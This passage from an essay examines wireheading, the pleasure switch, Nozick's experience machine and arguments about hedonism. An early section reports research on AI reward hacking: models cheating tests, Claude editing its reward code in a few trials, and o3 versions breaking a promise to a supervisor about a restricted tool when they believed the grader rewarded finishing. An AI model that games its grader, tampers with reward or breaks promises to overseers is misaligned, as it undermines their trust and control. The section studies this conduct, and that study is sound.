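In that later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdraws his argument that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was, as children do. A language model learns to produce text from a vast amount of writing, including writing about reward, before its reinforcement training begins. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward for that training to strengthen. Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022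 that training will produce agents that want reward, though he still expects that it won't happen spontaneously.

### Do language models pursue the score?

Language models sometimes cheat, for example by writing a program that produces the answers a test expects without solving the problem. Turner points out that this doesn't show they want reward for its own sake, because a model may have learned the shortcut as another way to finish a task. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which researchers gradually encouraged its model, Claude, to alter the program that calculated its reward. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong desire for reward, although a model that wanted reward but didn't notice the opportunity would have behaved the same way.

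A more direct test has to separate what a model's makers want from what earns it a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same test and measured how far their behaviour differed.

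They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's language model o3 that the company had saved at different stages of reinforcement training. These versions had received no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
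|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score. The documents may also have had other effects. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than it had before reading the documents, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had brought it to mind. This would affect both copies, though, so it can't easily explain why the gap between them was so much larger late in training.

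Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral importance, such as which of two equivalent styles to use in a computer program. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or developers. Training had not simply made them more obedient to everyone, since their preferences changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers.

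As a check, the researchers tried the method on models that others had trained to cheat for high scores. One of these shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, shifted far less.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a simpler case. The researchers asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray note beside the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

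In terms of the factory, these models often gave up paperclips to please whoever reads the counter. They did not set the counter themselves, and the experiment did not test whether they would. One reader of Turner's later essay thinks models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intend, but doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could.

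The experiment also doesn't show why the models follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, perhaps to avoid being altered, but their test can't show which kind a model is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds other possibilities, such as a model that wants people to use it, whatever its score. Similarly, a schoolgirl who studies only what earns marks may want the marks themselves, a place at university or her parents' approval, and a teacher couldn't tell which from her marks alone.

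Even a model that valued a high score for its own sake might not be a hedonist. It might pursue the score without feeling anything when it succeeded, like the cocaine users who worked for doses too weak to notice. If it seized control of the score and set it to the maximum, it would be a wirehead, but we still would not know whether it felt any pleasure.

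## What does refusing the switch show about what people want?

Most people say they would turn down a switch that gave them real pleasure for the rest of their lives. If they understand the offer and mean what they say, they want something the switch can't give them, and psychological hedonism is false.

The blog essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes an extreme version of the offer. Scientists will connect your brain to a machine that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch you and the machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere with you. According to the essay, most people say no and begin to see that they want things besides pleasure, such as visiting Costa Rica or helping the people they love. The essay gives no figures, so this is only one writer's experience of asking people.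 Philosophers' surveys on similar offers have had more mixed results.

### The argument from refusal

Suppose that a woman hears the offer and refuses. The argument against psychological hedonism then runs as follows.

1. She believes that accepting would give her more pleasure over her lifetime, after subtracting any pain, than refusing.
2. She is free to accept, and she refuses.
3. If she ultimately wanted only her own pleasure and the absence of pain, she would choose whatever she believed would give her the most pleasure after subtracting pain.
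4. So she ultimately wants something else as well.
5. Psychological hedonism says that nobody ultimately wants anything else, so it is false.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about everybody, so one such woman is enough to refute it. A hedonist could claim instead that nearly everyone wants only pleasure, and we would need to find many people like her to refute that. In either case, the argument doesn't show what else she wants.

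The conclusion follows if the first three claims are true. A hedonist can question whether the person offered the switch believes the offer, whether she would really refuse it, and whether people who want only pleasure always choose the option they expect to bring the most.

### Doubts about the offer

The woman may say she accepts the terms but still suspect that the machine will break down. One reader of the essay thinks the word "machine" makes people picture something like a morphine pump. If the woman expects the pleasure to be weak or the machine to fail, a hedonist can easily explain her refusal.

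Her doubts would have to be serious, though. Suppose her present life gives her 5 hedons an hour, and the switch will give her 100 if it works and none if it fails. She can expect more pleasure from accepting if she thinks the switch has more than a 5 per cent chance of working. If failure would mean pain of 200 hedons an hour, with nobody near enough to help, she would need to be more than about 68 per cent sure. A careful hedonist might therefore refuse a trip into deep space. We could find out whether this was her reason by asking if she would go once she was certain the machine worked.

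A person who refuses the switch may be wrong about what she would do. One reader calls what people say they would do "next to worthless", points to the hold the computer game *World of Warcraft* has over its players, and expects the streets would be deserted if the machine were easy to get. She gives up nothing by saying no, and it lets her think of herself as someone who wouldn't abandon her friends.

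This is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire answer as a choice. But giving in wouldn't show that she had wanted only pleasure all along. A man who breaks his diet may sincerely have wanted to lose weight. She might also give in to an urge, like the patient who begged her relatives to limit her access to her electrode.

### When the thought of the switch is unpleasant

The argument assumes that a hedonist considers future pleasure, but some hedonists say people do whatever feels better at the moment of choosing. On this view, the woman refuses because the thought of the switch horrifies her and saying no relieves the horror. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the similar examples of people who avoid the dentist, or who would love to see another continent but can't overcome their fear of flying.

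This version of hedonism can explain the refusal only if we drop the idea that she is trying to get as much pleasure as possible. Even if she lost 1,000 hedons to an hour of dread, the switch would make up for it in less than 11 hours.

It also doesn't explain why she feels the dread. If she is horrified because she would never see her son again, she must already care about seeing him. Her dread comes from that concern, so she can't want only to avoid the dread. The nervous flyer is different because he may be afraid without thinking the flight will take away anything he cares about.

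We could offer her a pill that made the thought of the switch pleasant. If she only wanted to stop feeling horrified, the pill would work as well as refusing, and she could have the pleasure too. If she turned it down because it would make her willing to leave her son, she would care about something other than how she feels. A determined hedonist could reply that she finds the thought of the pill unpleasant as well. But he can say this about anything she turns down, and if he always does, his theory no longer predicts what she will choose.

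Someone commenting on the essay quotes G. E. Moore, who thought that pleasure could be present in a desire without being the thing desired. For example, a man may enjoy planning a party, and the enjoyment may keep him at it, but his goal is the party. Moore added that people who expect to enjoy something hardly ever want the enjoyment alone.

Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* defends hedonism differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of a pleasure machine. Perhaps the woman came to love her son because being with him made her happy. But a desire that came from pleasure need not be a desire for pleasure. Someone who took up the piano to please her parents may keep playing for the music long after they have died.

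*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* adds some evidence from rats, which normally dislike very salty water but like it when their bodies are short of salt. In one experiment, researchers gave intense salt to rats that were short of it for the first time, and found the brain activity that goes with wanting at the first encounter. The rats had never enjoyed such strong salt, so remembered pleasure can't explain why they wanted it. This counts against the idea that every want comes from past pleasure, although wanting in Berridge's sense may differ from the desire that leads a person to refuse a switch after thinking about it.

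### Pleasure and preference satisfaction

A preference is satisfied when the world is as a person wants it to be, which is different from a feeling of satisfaction. A hedonist who says that the woman must have expected more satisfaction from refusing, or she would have accepted, confuses the two.

Suppose a man who is emigrating wants his dog to find a good home. If the dog finds one and he never hears about it, he gets what he wanted but no pleasure from it. If the dog dies and a kind neighbour writes that it is thriving, he gets the pleasure without getting what he wanted. A pleasure switch could make him feel that all his wishes had come true, even though it could not find the dog a home.

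We can also measure preference satisfaction in imaginary units, which some writers call utilons. The more highly a person ranks an outcome, counting everything he cares about, the more utilons it has. An outcome's utilons may depend partly on its hedons, but the two need not rise together.

Suppose the man with the roses values *p* hedons an hour at 10*p* / (*p* + 10) utilons, so that each extra hedon adds less than the one before, and values having real roses to tend at another 8 utilons.

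| Option | Hedons an hour | Utilons from pleasure | Utilons from roses | Total utilons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 5 | 3.3 | 8 | 11.3 |
| Switch | 100 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |

He stays in the garden even though it gives him 95 fewer hedons an hour. Making the switch stronger wouldn't change his mind, because under this formula pleasure is always worth less than 10 utilons to him. If the roses were worth only 4 utilons, the garden would total 7.3 utilons and he would leave for the switch, though he would still want roses for their own sake.

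People choose what they most prefer whether they accept the pleasure switch or refuse it, so that doesn't support psychological hedonism. Hedonism also requires that their preferences depend only on their own pleasure and pain. In the refusal argument, we test that claim by offering people much more pleasure and seeing whether they prefer the offer.

One reader of the essay suspects that people who say they want to travel or have friends may only want the burst of dopamine that comes with wanting, and suggests that a proper machine would stimulate wanting as well as liking. This might well make a person keener on the machine once she was connected, but she would still have to decide whether to connect based on the wants she had beforehand.

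### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers have mostly argued about refusal using a different device, a machine Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain while you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't know you were in the tank. You would choose your experiences two years at a time. In his 1989 version, Nozick asks whether you would connect for life. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so you needn't stay out to help other people. A random device can add some uncertainty to what you experience.

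Nozick expected people to refuse, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things as well as experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people haven't made.

Nozick's experience machine gives its user nearly all the experiences of an ordinary life. The novelist in the tank has ambitions, surprises and apparent friends, so if she would rather write a real novel that felt the same, she wants contact with reality. The switch gives only pleasure, so someone could refuse it because she wanted other experiences, such as seeing colours, following a story or thinking about mathematics, even if they were all illusory. She might then accept Nozick's machine and still not be a hedonist.

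A person might also accept the switch but refuse the machine. She may hate the idea of being wrong about her whole life, but the switch needn't give her any false beliefs. She could lie on a sofa knowing where she was and what was causing the pleasure. So we can't assume that people who refuse one device would refuse the other.

The machine raises a problem about memory that the switch can avoid. To believe in her success, the novelist must forget that she connected to the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Belshaw thinks the machine would have to change far more than that one memory, because an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust would find it odd. Ben Bramble worries that the machine might replace your consciousness with someone else's. According to the encyclopedia, such worries ignore the rules of the story. But anyone who has them doesn't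 expect the pleasure to be hers, so she can refuse the machine even if she wants only her own pleasure.

### What people say when they are already connected

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested Nozick's prediction by reversing his scenario. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, then asked whether they wanted to leave it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had no previous exposure to philosophy. He told each of three groups of 24 something different about the real life that awaited them.

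| Real life outside the machine | Wanted to leave |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all, most of the students should have wanted to leave. De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. Some sources, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cite only the 13 per cent who chose to leave, which makes the effect look larger than it was. That figure represents three of 24 students, all of whom were told that leaving meant going to prison.

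The Monaco group gives better evidence for the bias. A millionaire's life there would be real and probably very pleasant, yet half the students stayed where they were. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure easily explains that. But each student in a group of 24 counts for about four percentage points, so we can't put much weight on the exact figures. De Brigard still favours an explanation based on this kind of bias, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that people may also refuse because they dislike risk.

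The students may have had a good reason to stay. Basil Smith has argued that people want to keep their existing relationships, which they would lose by leaving the machine. A student who had just learned that her friends were simulated might still prefer them to strangers in Monaco. Weijers followed this up in *Experience machine experiments* (2018) with a survey that varied the relationships available in each scenario.

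Status quo bias weakens the argument that people want contact with reality, but refusing the switch still counts against psychological hedonism. If a woman keeps a less pleasant life because it is the one she knows, she gives up pleasure for something else. A hedonist would have to show that she overestimates how painful the change would be, or that she stays out of habit without wanting anything in particular, like someone who leaves the radio tuned to a dull station.

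### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's version removes the bias in favour of real life but may replace it with a bias in favour of the machine. Dan Weijers had already argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to connect. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side.

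Weijers first gave 79 people Nozick's original story, and only 16 per cent said they would connect. He gave another 82 people a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently. In this group, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be the best choice for him.

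Weijers also tested versions that fell between these two stories. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story, while still asking people about themselves, raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead raised it by another 12. That leaves about 11 points for Boris's divided past to explain, so the status quo accounts for only part of the difference.

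People's reasons for refusing Nozick's machine are more useful for testing psychological hedonism. About 34 per cent of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would fail. Another 10 per cent had, in Weijers's view, added something to it, and 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could share. If nobody belonged to more than one of these groups, they account for slightly more than half of the 66 refusals. Without them, about 31 people refused and 13 accepted, so about 70 per cent of those left still refused. Some of these refusers may have had doubts that they didn't write down.

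Some people refused because of their responsibilities to others. Guido Löhr got similar answers from philosophers in 2018, including "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Researchers treat such answers as mistakes when they want to know whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it, because Nozick told his readers not to worry about other people. But a philosopher who gives up a lifetime of pleasure for her husband and son is a counterexample to psychological hedonism. A hedonist may reply that she wants to avoid feeling guilty. That doesn't explain her refusal if she knows that the machine would make her forget them, since she would then feel no guilt.

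We can't use the answers about Boris in this way, because people were judging what would be best for somebody else. A respondent gets no pleasure from either of Boris's lives. She could say he should connect and still refuse to connect herself.

### The same pleasure, real or simulated

Boris's story also makes the machine much more enjoyable than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could value reality and still send Boris back to the machine, because Boris would get so much more pleasure there. The man with the roses does the same when his roses are worth only 4 utilons. Rowland thinks De Brigard's results support this explanation, since students were much more willing to leave for Monaco than for prison. But a hedonist would predict that difference too, so it doesn't show whether the students cared about anything besides pleasure.

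Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. The questionnaire didn't let them say the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. People who thought the lives were equally good should also have split about evenly between them.

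Boris loses no pleasure if he gets reality, and *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) calls this the "Freebie Problem". Suppose a respondent is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters, but allows a 1 per cent chance that contact with reality is worth as much as 50 hedons. Reality then has an expected value half a hedon higher, so she should choose it for Boris even though she is nearly certain that hedonism is true. The survey shows that most people think reality is worth having when it requires no loss of pleasure, but it doesn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for it.

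### From a machine to a pill

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested offers that would disrupt people's lives less than the machine would. They found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine, 53 per cent accepted a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent accepted a pill that improved how well they functioned.

The experience pill is closer to the switch than Nozick's machine, because it makes a person feel good without replacing the world she perceives. It also resembles the imaginary switch that takes up no time or attention, since she could swallow it and go on seeing her friends. If people wanted only pleasure, and believed the machine and the pill would give them equal amounts, they should have found the two equally attractive. The difference suggests that many people want the pleasure but don't want to lose their lives outside the machine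 to get it. People may also have preferred the pill because they are used to pills and trust them more than electrodes.

Nearly half the people still refused the experience pill. They may have worried about side effects or addiction, or they may have wanted their feelings to suit what was happening to them, as a man might not want to feel blissful at his mother's funeral. Someone with that wish wants something besides pleasure, even though the pill would change only his feelings and nothing else in his life.

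### A survey of bare pleasure

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, objects that Nozick's machine and its successors all offer too much to test hedonism. A person inside one could still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, so her decision to connect doesn't show that she would be content with pleasure alone. Inglis's machine instead gives everyone pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of survey respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

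The result is far below the 29 per cent who accepted Hindriks and Douven's machine and the 53 per cent who accepted their pill. We would expect this if part of the appeal of those offers came from the experiences that went with the pleasure. But Hindriks and Douven asked people about an offer to themselves, while Inglis asked about a future for everybody, which is closer to Smart's question about whether to welcome a world of electrode operators.

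A woman who rejects the switch as a future for humanity might still want it for herself. In that case, we would learn from her refusal what she thinks is good, but little about her own motives. If she understood that she would be connected too, her refusal is harder for a psychological hedonist to explain, because she rejected a future in which she would have had nothing but pleasure.

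## Can hedonism accept the wirehead, or avoid it?

A person can want something bad for him or refuse something good for him, so the switch might give people the best lives they could have even if nearly everyone refused it. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it, which differs from how useful, admirable or moral the life is. A man who enjoys a rival's bankruptcy may be better off for the enjoyment, even if nobody admires him for it.

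If only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, a person's well-being depends only on how much of each he feels. The man with the roses gets 5 hedons an hour in his garden, and a wirehead gets 100 from the switch. If they live equally long and feel no pain, the wirehead's life is 20 times as good for him. Most people find this hard to believe. They think someone who spends 50 years on a sofa with an electrode in his head has missed most of what makes a life good, even if he has enjoyed every minute.

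Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, attributes hedonism's decline among philosophers to Nozick's experience machine and to the much older charge that hedonism is a "philosophy of swine" because it reduces all value to a single common denominator. The wirehead case raises both objections. A hedonist can reply that the wirehead does have the best life, that our reaction to him is misleading, or that the switch doesn't give him the pleasure that matters most.

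### Welcoming the switch

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that enjoyment and suffering are the only things that ultimately matter, and he wants much more research into stimulating the brain for pleasure. Most pleasures wear off. He observes that television soon lost its novelty, and that even a Nobel prize reportedly keeps its winner elated for only about two weeks. Food and sex satisfy us quickly because our ancestors evolved limits that kept them from overdoing either. But nothing in nature stimulated their brains directly, so they evolved no limit on the pleasure of direct stimulation. Ng therefore expects it to multiply people's happiness, not just add a few per cent. He has offered to be the first human test subject and says he would pay millions of dollars for a machine.

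Ng does not recommend spending one's whole life at the switch. He expects people to go on wanting company, and doubts that the stimulation can match a full sexual relationship or the highest spiritual fulfilment. If people began to neglect their duties, he would supply the electricity only at certain hours. His users would live much like Smart's evening operator. However, if a life spent entirely at the switch contained more pleasure and made nobody else worse off, a consistent hedonist would have to call it better.

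Much of Ng's evidence for the pleasure comes from animals that kept pressing, but they may have wanted the stimulation without liking it. He cites rats that pressed until they were exhausted as evidence that the pleasure is intense, but cites people who used the current for no more than half an hour a day as evidence that it is not dangerously addictive. Perhaps those people stopped instead because they didn't find it very pleasant.

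The original objection is that the wirehead's life is poor even if he enjoys it, so better evidence of his pleasure would not answer it. A hedonist who accepts the wirehead needs a reason to trust hedonism more than this reaction. Sinhababu offers one in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He argues that when we attend to our own pleasure, we find that it is good, just as we find that a sound we hear has volume. Introspection is generally reliable about what experiences are like, he argues, so we should trust it here.

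Sinhababu argues that our other moral beliefs come from processes we have reason to distrust. Societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so whatever produces such beliefs must often go wrong. Evolution also shaped these processes to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, not to help them find moral truths. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. On this view, the belief that the wirehead's life is empty would also come from an unreliable process.

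One weakness is that introspection may show only that pleasure feels good. An ascetic can attend to the same feeling and deny that it is good in itself, whereas it would be odd to hear a sound and deny that it had any volume. The argument also treats a lack of trustworthy evidence that other things are good in themselves as evidence that they aren't. If our only thermometer reads 30 degrees but is broken, we don't know whether the day is hot or cold. Similarly, if we can't trust our belief that friendship is good in itself, we should say that we don't know whether it is.

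### Explaining the reaction away

Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* grants that we care about things besides our own happiness, but denies that this shows what is good for us. He imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. People want to smoke for its own sake, don't enjoy it and refuse a cure. If wanting something for its own sake proved that it was good for us, smoking would be the only thing good for these people.

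Silverstein also suspects that we judge a life connected to the machine by whether it is attractive or worthy of a human being, rather than by whether it goes well for the person living it. Such a life might be ugly, or leave important human abilities undeveloped, and still go well for that person. Nozick tried to exclude moral reasons for refusing the machine by giving everybody one, but it is harder to write a story that excludes these other reasons.

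The main part of Silverstein's argument explains where our desires come from. He draws on a theory by the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton that happiness strengthens the desires that lead to it and unhappiness weakens the others. Suppose a girl repeatedly finds that being deceived makes her miserable. In time, she comes to want the truth for its own sake, even when a lie would make her happier. She may also learn what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to miss it. So she learns to care about her friends and her work.

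These habits usually serve her well, but the machine is a rare case in which aiming directly at happiness would succeed. It still horrifies her because the habits persist even where they don't help. The part of Silverstein's argument about pursuing pleasure directly also applies to the wirehead, but the part about truth doesn't, because a wirehead need not be deceived.

In his 1999 essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, the philosopher David Pearce gives an evolutionary explanation for our revulsion at the thought of becoming wirehead rats. He thinks that animals that were naturally happy and free of anxiety tended to be outbred or eaten, and that natural selection attached our feelings to ideas about the world, since a feeling that was not about anything would not have helped our ancestors act. Rawlette (2010) adds that hedonism might even justify treating things other than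 pleasure as good in themselves, because people who do so may end up with more pleasure. If she is right, a hedonist should expect people to recoil from the switch.

Silverstein goes further and claims that hedonism is the best explanation of why all our desires lead back to happiness. This is much less convincing. Natural selection also shaped our desires, by favouring those that left more descendants, but we don't conclude that having descendants is the only thing good for us. Other goods, such as friendship, may also make us happy partly because we recognise that they are good for us.

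This kind of argument is also risky for the hedonist. If learning where a conviction came from should make us trust it less, we should be suspicious of the conviction that pleasure is good, since pleasure evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A hedonist can reply that introspection supports this conviction independently, but then the hedonist's case depends entirely on the argument from introspection. At best, the history of our desires weakens a reason for rejecting the wirehead's life, without giving us a reason to think that his life is the best one.

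### Pleasure as an attitude

Other hedonists say that the objection relies on a crude idea of pleasure. We imagine the wirehead feeling an endless warm tingle, and wonder why anyone would want such a life. According to the philosopher Fred Feldman, the pleasure that makes a life good is the attitude of being pleased about something. A mother can be pleased that her daughter passed an exam without having any particular sensation. He thinks that bodily sensations count as pleasures only because we are pleased to be having them.

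Cases of pain give some support for separating sensations from attitudes. *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner, 1992) describes patients who reported after a lobotomy that they still felt pain but no longer minded it. Sumner also recalls the ache in his legs after his first marathon, which he would have felt cheated to miss. Similarly, if the switch produced only a sensation, its owner might come to care very little about it, and Feldman could say that the owner's life was not going especially well.

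But a switch might produce the attitude as well, since being pleased about something presumably depends on the brain as much as feeling a tingle does. The drugs that make rats like sugar more seem to change both the sensation and the animal's response to it. A better device might make a man delighted with the current, or with something as trivial as his ceiling. He would then be as pleased as anyone has ever been, and on the basic version of Feldman's theory, he would again have the best life.

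Feldman considers versions of his theory that adjust the value of pleasure according to its object. In one version, pleasure is worth more when its object is true. This would reduce the value of pleasure for the novelist in Nozick's tank, who is pleased about a book she hasn't written, but not for the wirehead, who really is having the sensation that delights him. In another version, pleasure is worth more when its object deserves it, and we could say that a ceiling deserves less delight than a daughter's recovery from an illness. But then one person can have a better life than another who is equally pleased, because the first is pleased about better things. Many critics would say this theory no longer treats pleasure as the only good.

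Sumner doubts that even the basic version is hedonism in the traditional sense. If pleasure is a sensation, he finds it implausible that only pleasure is good, because we may not care about the sensation. If pleasure is an attitude, he finds the theory more plausible but thinks "enjoyment" would be a better word than "pleasure", though he regards this as almost a matter of terminology.

Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, reject the attitude view for a different reason. If someone asks why you like lemonade on a hot day, you may reply that it is pleasant. If its pleasantness were just your liking it, that reply would explain nothing. They conclude that pleasure is a feeling that very different experiences share. On this view, the wirehead would have as much pleasure as the current can give him.

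### Higher and lower pleasures

Mill answered the charge about swine by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He said we should rank two pleasures by asking people who know both, and that one is higher if they "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". Mill may have been thinking of Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates also relies on the judgement of someone experienced, and calculates that a philosopher king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's.

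If nobody who knew both the switch and the pleasures of poetry, music and conversation would give up those pleasures for any amount of pleasure from the switch, Mill could say that a wirehead who had lost them lived badly, however many hedons he got. But suitable judges are hard to find, because people who have only read about the switch don't know what it is like, and those who have used it may refuse to give it up because of an urge rather than because they think its pleasure is better. Mill could disqualify users driven by an urge, but he can't disqualify everyone who prefers the switch without assuming that its pleasure is worse, which the judges are supposed to decide.

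Even with good judges, Mill has to explain what makes the higher pleasure better. Crisp and Kringelbach think he means that its quality makes it more pleasant. Mill enjoyed the melodies of Weber's opera *Oberon*, and on this reading they were more pleasant than a cold drink, even if the drink gave a more intense sensation. Mill then remains a hedonist, but a sufficiently pleasant switch could be better than *Oberon*. Alternatively, he might mean that the opera is better for a reason other than its pleasantness, perhaps because it exercises the imagination. He could then rank it above the switch, but he would no longer be a hedonist, because he would be valuing something besides pleasure.

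Hedonists might avoid the wirehead if there were two kinds of pleasantness, one higher and one lower. Crisp and Kringelbach reason that the two kinds should then involve different brain activity, but brain-scanning studies have found strikingly similar patterns for food, sex, addictive drugs, music and the company of loved ones. The brain seems to add pleasure to different experiences using much the same circuits, which would also make it easier to compare those experiences when deciding what to do. Crisp and Kringelbach allow that combining these circuits with thought might produce a different kind of experience, but they know of no evidence that it does.

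If the brain does add pleasure in this way, the wirehead would not have to choose between higher and lower pleasures. He could turn on the switch while listening to *Oberon*, and if it worked like the drugs in the rats' hotspots, it might make the music itself more enjoyable. The objection to wireheading would then apply only to people who used the switch instead of doing anything else.

Sumner finds another idea in Mill. When Mill speaks of the pleasure of writing poetry, he seems to mean the writing together with the enjoyment of it, so no electrode could give that pleasure to someone who was not writing. This would explain what the wirehead is missing, and it would make his well-being depend partly on what he was doing, not just on how he felt. Sumner thinks we should accept this and keep one insight from hedonism, that nothing can make a person's life go better or worse unless it affects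 his experience.

### Pearce's alternative

Pearce wants to abolish suffering, but he doesn't want people to spend their lives at a switch. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He would rather change our genes to make the level around which our moods vary much higher. People would still feel better when things went well than when they went badly, but even their worst days would be pleasant.

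Such people would not have to get stuck doing one thing. Pearce notes in the original essay that drugs that increase dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding. In a revised version, Pearce (2026) points out that some people are already unusually happy and still think clearly, work and care for others. He also warns against changing the brain to increase liking but remove wanting. A creature altered this way might enjoy itself but have no motive to act, which he would count as wireheading.

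A society of wireheads would also struggle to last. People who would rather press a switch than do anything else are unlikely to raise children, and those who resisted the switch would leave more descendants. Happy parents with Pearce's genetic changes could still raise children and pass the changes on to them. For a hedonist who cares about future pleasure, this may be a decisive reason to prefer Pearce's plan to today's electrodes.

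It is not a reason to think the wirehead's own life is worse. Suppose the moods of Pearce's descendants average 80 hedons an hour, while the wirehead stays at 100. If machines look after the wirehead and provide for future generations, a hedonist must prefer the wirehead's life and count each dip in the more varied life as a loss. If both average 100, the hedonist must be indifferent between them.

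In the revised essay, Pearce accepts that flourishing involves achievement, relationships and knowledge as well as feeling good, and says his proposal would leave all of these intact. But if achievement, relationships and knowledge matter only because they bring pleasure, a perfect switch could replace them. He can explain why the varied life is better if they matter in themselves, but that explanation is no longer hedonist.

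### Getting what you want

Suppose a woman tries the switch for a month, learns everything she can about it, and asks a surgeon to connect her for life. The surgeon then connects a second woman against her will. Both get the same pleasure for the same number of years. A hedonist must say that their lives at the switch are equally good for them. The hedonist can condemn the surgeon for frightening the second woman, or for making other people live in fear of him. But if she used to get 5 hedons an hour and now gets 100, the hedonist must also say that the surgeon has greatly benefited her.

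On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. If the first woman prefers life at the switch to every other life open to her, she has what she most wants, so her life is going well. A desire theorist can therefore agree with the hedonist about her, although for a different reason. Anyone who thinks that every wirehead has a poor life needs a different theory.

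The second woman wanted to see her son grow up and to finish her degree, and the surgeon has prevented both. But the current may also give her an intense desire to stay connected. If only her present desires count, her life starts to go well as soon as her old desires fade, and the surgeon can make up for ignoring her wishes by changing them. A desire theorist could reply, as Parfit did about his addictive drug, that we should consider what she prefers for her life as a whole. This reply works if she still wishes he had left her alone. If the current has changed this preference too, the theorist must give more weight to the preferences she had before the surgery.

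We might discount her new preferences because the surgeon produced them and she had no say. This seems reasonable, but the rule is hard to state precisely, since parents and advertisers also give people desires they didn't choose. Hedonism and desire theories may not disagree about her. Bramble (2016) notes that the philosopher Chris Heathwood counts as both a hedonist and a desire theorist, because he explains pleasure in terms of desire.

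In a passage Sumner quotes, James Griffin considers a milder case. Griffin says that even if a "personal despot" could give him more desirable experiences than he could give himself, he would want to remain his own master because that would be a better life for him, "at least so long as your record would not be much better than mine". The surgeon's record is 20 times better than the second woman's. So even someone who shares Griffin's preference might have to admit that the surgeon's patient is better off, unless they can say how much pleasure makes up for losing control of one's life.

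Sumner's more general objection to desire theories is that a desire can be satisfied without the person ever knowing, as with the emigrant's wish for his dog. Sumner doubts that this makes anyone's life go better. If it did, the second woman's life would improve whenever her son passed an exam, even though she no longer remembered having a son.

### Lists of several goods

Some philosophers think that several things are good for us whether or not we want them. A typical list might include pleasure, knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life. Nozick's view is similar in one respect, because he thought that contact with reality matters even for people who don't desire it.

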